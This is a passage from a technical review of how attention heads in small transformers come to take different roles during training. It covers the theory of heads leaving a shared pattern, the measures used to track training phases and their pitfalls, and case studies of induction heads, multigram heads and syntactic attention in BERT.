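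Yüksel and colleagues prove that the remaining heads follow their best value matrix with a lag, which is small if that matrix changes slowly. They then approximate the lag as zero, which their simulations support, and prove that the departing head's attention and value matrix converge to those for position 2 in this approximate system. The head must start with a slight preference for position 2 over the less important positions, it must already have lowered the loss below the plateau, and it must give some attention to a position beyond the first two. The theorem also assumes that the head never returns to position 1, which is a stronger condition than the others because it concerns the whole course of training.

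The proof was difficult because the output can be correct before the roles are fully separate. If a head splits its attention equally between positions 1 and 2 and has the value matrix 3.4U(2), it supplies the required 1.7U(2) at position 2. It also produces an unwanted 1.7U(2) at position 1, which two other heads can cancel with −0.85U(2) each. The loss is then the same as if the head had moved completely. The theorem shows that the head's attention eventually leaves position 1 but gives no rate, and the last part of the move can take a long time. During this period, specialisation would look incomplete in the attention pattern, although the model's predictions had already reached the next stage.

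A similar theorem covers each later departure, but it assumes that the heads which left earlier have settled perfectly into their roles and that the next head gives no attention to their positions. No single theorem therefore covers the whole process, from nearly equal heads at the start through every departure. In the full simulation, the second departure begins at about τ = 300. When the approximate equations are restarted at the beginning of each stage, they closely reproduce the simulated attention and value matrices, including the temporary negative components.

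A small transformer trained on the Markov chain has the same negative components. The model keeps only the parts needed for the task, so it has no feedforward layer and no residual connection, which would carry each position's vector past the attention layer. Its context contains six positions in three groups of two. As head 2 moves to the second group, the value matrices of heads 1 and 3 become negatively aligned with A(2). Later, head 3 moves to the third group and head 1 becomes negatively aligned with A(3). Head 2 isn't needed to offset the unwanted output this time, because that output comes from group 1, which head 2 no longer attends to.

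The cancellation is a more specific test of the theory than the presence of stages, since many models learn in stages. The match is still only qualitative. The transformer and the regression model have different losses and time scales, so the equations do not predict at which training step a head will leave the shared pattern.

### What changes the number of stages

How much the heads differ at the start affects how fast the model learns and how far it gets. In the minimal transformer, the value matrices start at zero and the attention parameters start as random numbers between −u and u. Smaller values of u slowed the sequence of stages. With u = 0, the heads were identical and the model never got beyond the first pattern. Three heads that always do the same thing can read from only one group in this way, so they need to differ at the start for the model to use its full capacity.

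A smaller gap in importance brings the stages closer together. Yüksel and colleagues varied the ratio between the importance of neighbouring groups, which is 1.7 in the main run. At 1.5, the three stages were less distinct, and at 1.3 they overlapped. With equally important groups, the model learned in two stages, first one pattern and then the other two together. The theorems do not cover this last case because they require all the feature matrices to have different sizes.

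The amount of training data determines how many stages the model completes before its predictions on new sequences stop improving. When the training set fell below certain sizes, the best model used fewer groups, and with little data it relied only on the most important positions. Stopping training when performance on held-out data is best produces a model that ignores part of the relevant context.

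That may be an advantage when data are scarce. Each feature matrix has 2,500 entries, and a model that estimates all three from a few sequences may do worse on new data than one that estimates only the most important matrix. The paper suggests that stopping early could let a transformer choose a suitable context length automatically, but its experiments give only weak evidence of this benefit.

The minimal model went through the same stages when it received new examples at every step, so the stages do not require repeated training on a limited dataset. Removing weight decay made almost no difference, and the sequence was qualitatively unchanged when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The stages also appeared when the most important group was furthest back, and were generally easier to see in that arrangement. In transformers with two layers,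 the first stage was less pronounced.

### Overlapping features and unequal heads

The theorems assume that the feature matrices are orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two add up to zero. A head that learns one matrix therefore learns no part of another, and the order in which the matrices are learned depends only on their sizes. If the matrices overlapped, a head that had learned the first would already have learned part of the second, and the order could also depend on the overlap.

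The main transformer experiments do not test this possibility, because they use independent random feature matrices. Two random orthogonal 50 × 50 matrices typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the assumption nearly holds. The theory also requires uncorrelated inputs, but only the first 12 symbols in each Markov sequence are strictly uncorrelated, because every later symbol depends on earlier ones.

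In one variation, the groups overlapped, so some positions belonged to two groups. The model still learned in stages, but the order of the stages differed between transformers with three and four heads. The overlap means it is no longer clear which positions matter most. Ordinary text is probably closer to this case than to three separate groups.

The theorem assumes that heads start out nearly equal in both their attention and their value matrices. Ordinary random initialisation usually meets only the first condition, because attention starts out nearly even but the value matrices are unrelated. The full transformer started from random weights and still had a shared phase, which suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. But Varre and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of in-context counting in which the initial weights made each head attend to a different token.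 Those heads had no shared pattern to leave, and the setup removed the stages from training.

Attention in the regression model also depends only on position. An induction head in a language model has to attend to tokens based on their content, so the correct position changes from text to text, and the theorems do not apply to it.

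## How the phases are measured

Researchers can inspect every attention pattern in a model with three heads, but for dozens of heads and hundreds of checkpoints they need summary measures of the heads, weights or activations. All of these measures lose information, and several can have the same value whether the heads share an attention pattern or have developed different ones.

### Similarity, entropy and participation

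Verma computes three such numbers for a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, trained on modular addition. The first is mean pairwise cosine similarity. Verma puts each head's attention weights on a batch of examples into one vector, then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of heads in a layer and over all layers.

The second is the spread of attention entropy. The entropy of an attention pattern a is

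H(a) = −Σ a(j) log a(j).

The attention entropy H is 0 when a head puts all its attention on one position, and it reaches its maximum, log T, when the head attends evenly to T positions. The entropy spread is the standard deviation of H across the heads in a layer, averaged over layers.

Suppose one head has attention weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) over three positions and another has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.17 and each has a squared length of 0.66, so their cosine is 0.17/0.66, or about 0.26. The cosine is low because the heads attend mostly to different positions. But both heads have an entropy of 0.64, because entropy depends on the sizes of the weights and not on where they fall. The entropy spread is therefore zero, as it would be for two identical heads, so it does not detect this specialisation.

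Entropy spread can also rise when heads have not taken on different roles. Heads with the attention weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) put the most weight on the same position and have a cosine similarity of 0.90, yet their entropies are 0.64 and 1.04, which gives a spread of 0.20. Verma also trained 15 models on random labels, where there is no rule to learn, and their entropy spread still peaked at 0.087 on average. A small rise is therefore weak evidence that heads have divided up a task.

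The problem with cosine similarity is still the high score of untrained heads, which persists even when their attention is not perfectly even. Any attention pattern over T positions equals 1/T at every position plus a list of deviations d that add up to zero. The cosine of two patterns is then

(1/T + d·d′) / √((1/T + |d|²)(1/T + |d′|²)).

Before training, the deviations are small and the 1/T terms dominate. For example, (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.36, 0.32) put the most weight on different positions but have a cosine of 0.995. Verma's sequences have only three positions, which adds to the problem. The first position in this kind of model can attend only to itself, so one of the three rows in every head's attention table is the same whatever the head has learned. Even if two heads each attended to a single position per row, and to different positions in the other two rows, their similarity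 would still be 1/3.

Subtracting 1/T from every weight before taking the cosine removes this baseline, but the score then no longer reflects how large the differences are. The nearly even pair scores −0.5, the same as the specialised pair (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

The participation ratio, Verma's third measure, has the same blind spot. It starts from a covariance matrix with one row and one column per head, whose entries show how strongly the patterns of two heads vary together. If the matrix has eigenvalues e(1), …, e(H), the ratio is

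R = (Σ e(k))² / Σ e(k)².

R equals H when all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 when only one of them is nonzero. Verma rescales it to (R − 1)/(H − 1), which runs from 0 to 1. For two heads with equal variance and correlation ρ, the rescaled ratio is (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²). Over the three positions of the example, ρ is −0.5 for both the nearly even pair and the specialised pair, so the rescaled ratio is 0.6 for both. It is 0 for two identical heads and also for two heads with exactly opposite patterns.

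In Verma's main run, the rescaled ratio fell from 0.86 at the first checkpoint to 0.13 at the last, which means the variation became concentrated in fewer directions. This could happen because the heads became alike or because one came to vary far more than the others, and the only way to tell is to examine the patterns themselves. Verma treats all these numbers as measures of redundancy between heads, not of what each head does. Their main advantage is that they are quick to compute. Calculating the first two every ten steps added about 3% to the training time.

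### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) starts from the loss instead of from attention. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used it to follow a small language model and a regression transformer through training. Let w\* be a set of weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

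V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC.

For a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1. With the loss x⁴ + y⁴, the region's width shrinks only as ε^(1/4) in each direction, so its area shrinks as ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. A lower LLC therefore means that the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss, and in that sense the model is simpler. Steepness changes c but not the exponent, so the losses x² and 9x² both have an LLC of 1/2.

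Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a model with millions of weights, so researchers disturb the weights at random and record how much the loss rises. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w\*).

The sampler draws weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w\*|²). Here n is the number of examples, β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ controls how closely it stays to w\*. In practice, it takes gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards w\*, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

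For the loss x² and γ = 0, the sampled weights have a variance of 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is exactly 1/2. Raising γ to 2nβ lowers the estimate to 1/4. The same γ gives 0.45 for the loss 9x², although the true LLC is 1/2 in both cases. The estimate can therefore depend on the loss's steepness even though the LLC does not. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in practice, with the estimate for the same trained model varying log-linearly with γ.

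The estimate does not settle if the sampler's step size is too small, and it can diverge if the step is too large. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the standard sampler could also produce plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. A version that rescales the step for each weight gave steadier curves for individual heads and failed visibly when the step was too large. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a way to calibrate the settings on deep linear networks, whose true LLC is known. No such check exists for transformers, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) leaves the best way to tune such samplers to future work.

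### Refined versions and stage boundaries

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as a single head, and keeps the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. A researcher can combine the two by varying only one head's weights and computing the loss on code.

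The refined LLCs of a model's parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole model. With the loss (1 − ab)² and a = b = 1, the LLC is 1/2, because a can grow while b shrinks without changing the product. Varying only a or only b also gives 1/2, so the two refined LLCs sum to 1.

Refined LLCs have to be compared with an untrained baseline, just as attention patterns do. Before training, no head has a distinct role, so permutation symmetry alone makes the heads' refined LLCs similar. Later in training, two heads that read from different but equally important positions may still have equal values. Data refinement can separate such heads, but only if the researcher chooses a kind of data that one head handles more than the other.

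Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC of the whole model to divide training into stages. They place the boundaries at flat points in the LLC curve, which they also call plateaus, although the loss may still be falling there. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of about nL + λ log n, where L is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another and an LLC 10 higher. The simpler solution, with the lower LLC, is favoured until n reaches about 9,100, and the more accurate one is favoured after that. The LLC should stay constant between such changes. However, transformers are trained by gradient descent, and its general connection to Bayesian inference is still unclear.

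In five language-model runs with different random seeds, this method found the same first four stages each time, but it divided the fifth stage further in three of the runs. In the regression transformer, curvature measures based on the loss's second derivatives showed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC detected, so the LLC is more sensitive. Whether a boundary marks the start of specialisation depends on what the attention heads do there, which Hoogland and colleagues and Wang and colleagues examined separately.

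The definition requires w\* to be a minimum, but a model in the middle of training has rarely reached one. The sampler can then find weights with a lower loss than w\*, and the estimate can become negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by making γ large enough, but they consider it an open problem why this works. Data refinement makes the requirement harder to meet, because a model trained on mixed text is unlikely to be at a minimum for code alone.

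The true LLCs of transformers are unknown, so Wang and colleagues trust only the order of the estimates, expecting a head with a higher estimate to have a higher true LLC. Even this could fail, as with the losses x² and 9x², which have equal LLCs but different estimates.

The estimates also take a lot of computation. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a GPU for one run of a language model with 3 million weights. Verma tested whether entropy spread could substitute for them with less computation by comparing it with LLC estimates at 11 checkpoints of a single run. The correlation was 0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.82.

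An interval this wide makes a strong negative relationship unlikely, but it is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong positive one. Verma concludes that the measures complement each other and does not claim that one can replace the other. The data do not establish that they are complementary, because noise in the LLC estimates would lower the correlation even if both measures tracked the same thing. The interval also assumes that the checkpoints are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints of one run tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. It would take about 19 independent checkpoints for the interval around a correlation of 0.46 to exclude zero.

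### Effective rank and early warnings of grokking

Researchers who study grokking often measure how many directions a model's weights or activations use. They take the singular values σ(k) of a matrix, which give its strength along a set of perpendicular directions, and turn them into shares p(k) = σ(k)²/Σσ². The spectral entropy is −Σ p log p, and the effective rank is the exponential of that entropy. A matrix with ten equally strong directions has an effective rank of 10. Some researchers don't square the singular values, which raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.75 when those values are 3 and 1.

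*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies spectral entropy to activations. It takes the covariance matrix of the activations just before the output, uses each eigenvalue's share of the total as p, and divides the entropy by its maximum, log d, where d is the number of dimensions. In ten runs on modular arithmetic, this normalised entropy fell below about 0.61 before the model generalised, by 1,020 steps on average. With 128 dimensions, 0.61 corresponds to an effective rank of about 19. The threshold was 0.655 for a task on permutations, so it is not the same for every task. The entropy also fell in networks without attention that never generalised, so a fall is not enough to predict grokking.

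Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposed a measure that uses the correct answers to test questions. It groups the activations for test questions by their correct answer and computes

ILDR = mean squared distance between group centres / mean squared distance from an example to its own centre.

A high ratio means that questions with the same answer have similar activations. Golwala sets a flag when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Over eight seeds, the flag came 950 steps before grokking on average, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. The total size of the weights, another common signal, crossed its threshold about 450 steps after grokking. The timing of a signal based on slowly changing gradients ranged from 2,300 steps before grokking to 6,500 steps after it.

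The lead disappeared when half of the possible questions were in the training set, and with 40% the flag came 500 steps late. Golwala attributes this to internal reorganisation and generalisation happening almost together when data are plentiful. But those two runs grokked at steps 3,100 and 3,000, and no flag was possible before the baseline at step 3,000. The design alone rules out a useful lead, so these runs barely test the explanation. ILDR also uses labelled test data, so it is partly a more sensitive measure of generalisation and not a forecast from the training data. Restricted and excluded loss require even more knowledge of the solution, because they track how far a model relies on a particular known mechanism.

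### An audit of effective rank at grokking

A measurement at the moment of grokking may not describe the model that training finally produces. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) tested this by continuing to train models long after they had generalised. It dates grokking to the first step with at least 90% test accuracy, then looks for the step at which the effective rank has completed 90% of the fall from its value at grokking to its final level.

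The transformer experiments used a one-layer model on addition modulo 59. In the main set, Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at one of seven values, with three seeds each. Only 16 of these 21 runs reached 90% accuracy. In all but one (92%) of the runs that generalised and lasted long enough to show a final effective rank for the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, the rank was higher at grokking than at the end. The median ratio of the two was 1.34.

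The excess was larger in networks without attention, typically three to five times the final value, and it could hide a real difference between models. For example, two settings had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking, but after long training the first was still at 42 and the second had fallen to 12.

The fall in effective rank finished about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking in the networks without attention, and about 27,000 steps after in the transformers. In a smaller experiment with few seeds, adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, moved much of the fall to after grokking. The transformer had completed only 25% of the fall by the time it generalised, compared with 87% without layer normalisation. Comparing effective ranks at grokking could therefore reflect how far each model has compressed so far instead of where it will end up.

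The final level can also be misleading. In some runs, the effective rank settled near 22 and then dropped to about 4 much later, so a researcher who stopped at the first plateau would have mistaken it for the final level. The audit therefore checks that the final level has stopped changing, excludes runs that did not fully generalise, and does not rank settings when too few remain. Truong's results show why the last rule is needed, since the correlation between weight size and the time of compression fell from 0.95 with five settings to 0.29 with nine.

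In the audit, Truong disputes an earlier claim that low-rank structure appears at the same time as generalisation, but does not accuse any particular study of drawing a false conclusion from a snapshot. The audit's result is compatible with Truong and colleagues' finding that spectral entropy falls before grokking, because that finding concerns a partial fall to a threshold, measured in activations, while the audit tracks nearly the whole fall in weights. Other quantities, such as some measures of periodic structure, rise around grokking while effective rank falls. A claim of "compression at grokking" can therefore be tested only if it specifies the quantity, the part of the network and the time of measurement.

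### Dividing a run into states

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) identified the phases with a hidden Markov model. They trained each network with 40 random seeds and recorded 14 summaries of its weights at every checkpoint, including their average size, their variance and statistics of their singular values. The model assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unseen states, each with its own typical values for the 14 summaries and its own probabilities of moving to other states.

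Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The resulting map shows the routes that runs take through training. On modular addition, every run began in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, while others passed through state 2, or through states 5 and 2, and generalised later. The researchers call a state a detour if some runs skip it and spending time in it is associated with slower convergence.

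The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in convergence time on modular addition. Part of this fit is probably automatic, because if runs have similar lengths, one that converges late must spend a larger share of its time in the states before convergence. Hu and colleagues point out that they are not forecasting convergence time, since they use the whole path of a run.

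A hidden Markov model assigns every checkpoint to a state even if training is smooth, so the existence of states is not evidence of distinct phases. In image classification on CIFAR-100, training was smooth and similar across seeds, yet the map still showed a chain of states. The model can also miss a phase, as it did on modular addition, where the training loss fell almost to zero within state 1. The method also does not measure whether heads have shared a pattern, because the 14 summaries do not compare heads with one another.

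Whether training takes a detour depends on the architecture and training method as well as the task. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation and made other stabilising changes, the modular-addition model converged about 30 times faster and all runs followed the same route.

### How analysis can create or hide a phase

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a short shared phase, and a late first checkpoint leaves no untrained baseline. The first of Verma's 11 checkpoints is labelled "init" but was saved after 100 epochs, so its participation ratio of 0.86 was measured after training had begun. Spacing also limits the precision of lead times. Golwala recorded the measures every 100 steps, so a reported lead can be wrong by almost 100 steps in either direction.

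Plotting training time on a linear or logarithmic axis can change the apparent number of phases. Consider a quantity that approaches its final value exponentially, following 1 − exp(−t/τ). On a linear axis, it rises fastest at the start and then levels off. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve looks flat at first, then rises and flattens again, which suggests a plateau followed by a sudden change.

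The choice of a linear or logarithmic time axis also affects where an automatic method places phase boundaries. The slope with respect to log t is t times the slope with respect to t, so both are zero at the same points, but they can fall below a threshold for "nearly zero" at different times. For example, a curve that grows like log t has a constant slope on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis its slope is proportional to 1/t and eventually falls below any threshold, so the same method would report a plateau.

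Smoothing removes noise but can also remove a short phase. In Verma's main run, the entropy spread peaked at 0.201 in the raw data and at about 0.10 after smoothing. The smoothed peak is close to the 0.087 average for random labels, but the two can be meaningfully compared only if both curves were processed the same way. The method of combining layers also affects the result. The final participation ratio is 0.13 if we take the median across layers and 0.25 if we take the mean.

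The measured timing of each phase depends on the threshold used to define it. Truong counts a model as having grokked at 90% test accuracy, Golwala at 95%, and Truong and colleagues at 99%. A stricter definition puts grokking later and lengthens the lead of any warning signal, so the leads of 950 and 1,020 steps are not directly comparable. In the audit, tightening the tolerance for "compressed" from 20% to 5% of the fall raised the measured delay between grokking and compression from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time to grokking.

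Averaging over seeds can make sudden changes look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their mean climbs steadily even though no single run does. Their median jumps halfway through and hides how much the timing varies. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a related effect across model sizes. Results fell into a high and a low group depending on the seed, so the choice of seed could make improvement with size look either abrupt or smooth. Hu and colleagues recommend using many seeds, partly because the unusual runs can be the most informative.

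The order of the calculation also matters for attention heads, because they can swap roles between runs. Suppose head 1 has the pattern (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and head 2 has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in half the runs, and the patterns are swapped in the other half. Averaging each head's pattern over the runs first gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) for both, so their cosine is 1 even though the heads have specialised in every run. Computing the cosine within each run and then averaging gives the correct value of 0.26.

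## How attention heads differentiate in small language models

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide the training of a small language model into five stages, then looked for what changed in each. The model has two layers of eight heads, no feedforward layers and about 3 million weights. It trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text that includes computer code. Nobody designed this text to give the heads a common pattern, so they might specialise without ever sharing one.

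### From word pairs to induction heads

In the first stage, which ends at step 900, the model learns which tokens tend to follow which. The researchers counted these pairs in the training data and compared the resulting probabilities with the model's predictions. The match was closest near the end of the stage, when the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value.

A transformer can predict the next token from the current one without using its attention heads, because the residual connection carries the current token's vector straight to the output. The model therefore has a simple solution available early in training, but this is not evidence that its heads share a pattern.

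Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model learns common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the pieces that make up "Linux" and "Python". Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with its loss at the same position in ordinary text, so that any general improvement would largely cancel out. The model also starts to use word order. Deleting token position information barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

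The induction circuit then forms in two stages. From step 6,500 to 8,500, two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the preceding token. From step 8,500 to 17,000, this continues, and two second-layer heads become induction heads. The researchers measured both kinds of attention on random sequences, where memorised phrases don't help. During the second stage, the model's loss at the 500th token of a passage also falls relative to its loss at the 50th, so it is using earlier text better. In a passage about a family called Dursley, for example, it gets better at completing the name after its first appearance. The researchers found no significant change after step 17,000.

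The weights of the future circuit start to change before its attention patterns do. The researchers measured how strongly one head reads what another writes with the composition score

|MW| / (|M||W|),

where W combines the value and output matrices of the first-layer head, and M combines the query and key matrices of the second-layer head. The scores between the future previous-token heads and the future induction heads begin to rise in the second stage. Heads with similar attention patterns may therefore already have weights that differ in ways tied to their later roles.

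Some first-layer heads also attend more to the previous token during the second stage. Of all these measurements, this comes closest to a shared pattern, but it is limited to those heads and does not show what they copy.

Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in every run. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model with three more seeds, some runs lacked the third stage, in which the LLC falls. Of the four runs they compared, two ended with a pair of previous-token heads and a pair of induction heads, and two ended with one of each. The order of learning was more consistent across runs than the number of heads.

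### A regression model that first does without its examples

Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learns in-context linear regression. The vector w it must infer averages to zero over all sequences, so the best prediction that ignores the examples is 0. During the first 1,000 steps, the model's predictions shrink towards 0. The mean square of the predictions reaches a minimum of 0.1 shortly afterwards, which is less than the variance of the noise in the answers (0.125).

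This could simply mean that the model starts by giving small answers. To test this, the researchers trained other models on a limited set of vectors, whose average was not exactly zero. Early in training, these models' answers were closer to those given by the average vector than to 0, so the models had learned something about the task.

From step 1,000 to 40,000, the model learns to use the examples. Towards the end of this stage, several heads come to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input, such as the previous token or earlier answers. From step 40,000 to 320,000, predictions keep improving for typical inputs but get worse for unusually large ones. Many weights in the final normalisation layer also fall to zero, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC during this period. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage. All five seeds went through the same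 five stages.

Both models therefore begin with the best prediction they can make from the current token alone. That early agreement is again in the output and doesn't show that the heads are alike, because several heads could produce an answer of 0 either by contributing nothing or by making different contributions that cancel.

### Why induction comes later

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why a transformer might learn fixed sequences before induction. The transformer receives a list of L random numbers and has to produce two outputs. The first is the third number from the end, which stands in for a fixed four-token sequence. The second is the output of an induction head, which is an average of earlier numbers in the list, with more weight on those that come right after a number matching the last one. The first output has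 weight α/(1 + α) and the second has weight 1/(1 + α).

The first layer trains first, until it copies the preceding number to each position. The second layer then has one head that attends only by position and another that attends only by content. A single parameter controls the positional head's attention, and it starts changing at a normal rate. The content head's attention depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight, which both start at a small value σ and stay equal, so they grow slowly at first. Their common value w follows

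w(t) = σ exp(rt), with r proportional to w\*²/((1 + α)²L),

where w\* is the value that w has to reach. The plateau before the induction head emerges therefore lasts for a time proportional to

(1 + α)² L log(1/σ) / w\*².

Doubling the length of the list makes the plateau twice as long, and so does reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001. Raising α from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long. The theorem shows that the error on the fixed sequence can fall by 99% before the error on induction has fallen by 1%.

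The factor L appears because the induction output is small, being an average over many random numbers. Learning it lowers the loss only slightly, so the gradient is weak. In real text, a repeated name can greatly improve the model's predictions even in a long passage, so this dependence on length may not hold there.

The theorem explains the order of learning but not how heads become different, because its setup assigns each head a role in advance. The setup also trains the two layers separately, whereas in Hoogland and colleagues' model the heads of both layers start to fit together long before induction appears.

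More recent experiments show that earlier training can make induction heads form sooner. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a 144-head model trained from scratch formed its induction heads between about 15 million and 30 million words into training. Models given weights from a "donor" model that had been trained on English or on sequences of parts of speech formed them earlier. The model with the English donor had its largest advantage in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, when it had induction heads and the model trained from scratch did not. That advantage was about 30%.

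In the same experiments, 12 different heads became induction heads across three runs from scratch, and none did so in more than one run. With the English donor, only four heads became induction heads across three runs, and three of them did so in every run. These results fit the permutation symmetry of the architecture, but that symmetry does not require heads to share a pattern before they specialise.

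### Heads that are equally complex but do different things

Wang and colleagues tracked each attention head in Hoogland and colleagues' model, using the weight-refined LLC to measure its complexity. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm that used only these curves sorted the heads into groups that largely matched their functions.

To identify the heads' functions independently, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average (mean ablation) and examined the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. The second layer has two induction heads and six "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences, including some with gaps, such as "prevent … from". The first layer has two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and five multigram heads. Among the multigram heads in each layer, the number of memorised sequences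 accounted for about 80% of the variation in final complexity. The induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low complexity.

The clusters are less reliable than they look, because each layer has only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. The clusters mostly carried over to the other three runs, although the method put some heads in the wrong cluster.

The similar start of the curves is weak evidence for a shared phase, since untrained heads already have similar refined LLCs. Heads with similar curves later in training can still differ. Head 0:0 (layers and heads are numbered from 0) had a curve shaped much like those of the other first-layer multigram heads, but at step 8,500 it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and ablations distinguished it from the others for much of training.

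Ablations at step 8,500 give more direct evidence of what the heads had in common. At that point, the heads that later became previous-token, current-token and induction heads were all helping to predict simple multigrams. Many heads were therefore doing the same kind of work, but already on different tokens. Head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", while head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". If the heads had learned one shared pattern, ablating them would have affected the same tokens. A shared phase could still have ended before then, since the model was already a sixth of the way through training.

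The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly identical refined LLCs at the end of training, but 1:6 has a clearly higher one on computer code. Consistent with this, ablating 1:6 most harms the prediction of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while 1:7 matters more for ordinary language.

Head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6, so the two did not start as identical induction heads that later split. Wang and colleagues confirmed this timing by ablating each head in turn and observing when the remaining one began to improve predictions late in a passage.

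Other measurements support the division between induction heads and the rest. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data, and found that one of the main directions of variation corresponded to the same model's induction circuit. In the larger Pythia-70M, the difference between refined LLCs on code and on general text also picked out the only previous-token head and all but one of the induction heads.

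### First-layer heads that come to support the second layer

Some heads kept memorising sequences throughout training but changed which ones they handled. To detect this, Wang and colleagues computed refined LLCs on the predictions of a separate one-layer transformer. A one-layer model can learn only simple multigrams, so these values measure how much a head's weights matter for simple sequences.

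Early in training, the new curves resembled those for ordinary text. From the third stage onwards, the values for the first-layer multigram heads fell relative to those for ordinary text. The values for the second-layer multigram heads rose, then declined only in the last stage. Wang and colleagues interpret this as first-layer heads ceasing to handle simple sequences and starting to pass information to the second layer.

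Individual sequences showed the same trend. By the end of training, second-layer head 1:0 had taken over predicting "ago" in phrases about time, although it had played no visible part in this at step 8,500. Head 0:7 stopped completing words such as "transactions" and began to affect the prediction of closing brackets and quotation marks, which second-layer head 1:5 specialises in.

Ablating head 0:7 shows that it matters for brackets but doesn't show how its information reaches the output, so the researchers used path patching. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, ran the model, and stored head 1:5's output. They then ran the intact model, substituting only this stored output. Any increase in loss had to come from the effect of the first-layer heads on 1:5.

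For nested brackets, such as quotation marks inside parentheses, the substitution began to raise the loss at about the time the refined LLCs had suggested. For simple parentheses, it raised the loss during the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training. Head 1:5 had therefore come to depend on the first layer for nested brackets. The composition scores between the multigram heads of the two layers also rose together during the fourth stage. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the multigram circuit.

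This differentiation is between layers. Permutation symmetry does not apply here, because swapping a first-layer head with a second-layer head generally changes the output. The two groups could therefore become different without breaking a symmetry, and the theory of identical heads leaving a saddle does not explain their different roles.

### Syntactic attention and a test of its role

The evidence so far comes from observing training or from removing parts of a model at a given checkpoint. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead intervened in the training of BERT, a 12-layer masked language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

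Some heads in such models attend from a word to the words it is grammatically connected to. For example, one head may link verbs to their objects, and another may link nouns to their adjectives. To measure this, the researchers used the attention weights of the best head for each kind of link to predict the grammatical links in a sentence, then counted how many were correct.

In all three seeds, this score rose abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The model's accuracy on BLiMP, a test that asks it to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards. To test whether the attention was necessary for the grammar, the researchers added a term to the loss:

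new loss = original loss + λ Σ γ(i, j).

The sum is over pairs of grammatically connected words i and j, and γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The results below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 0.74 |
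| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

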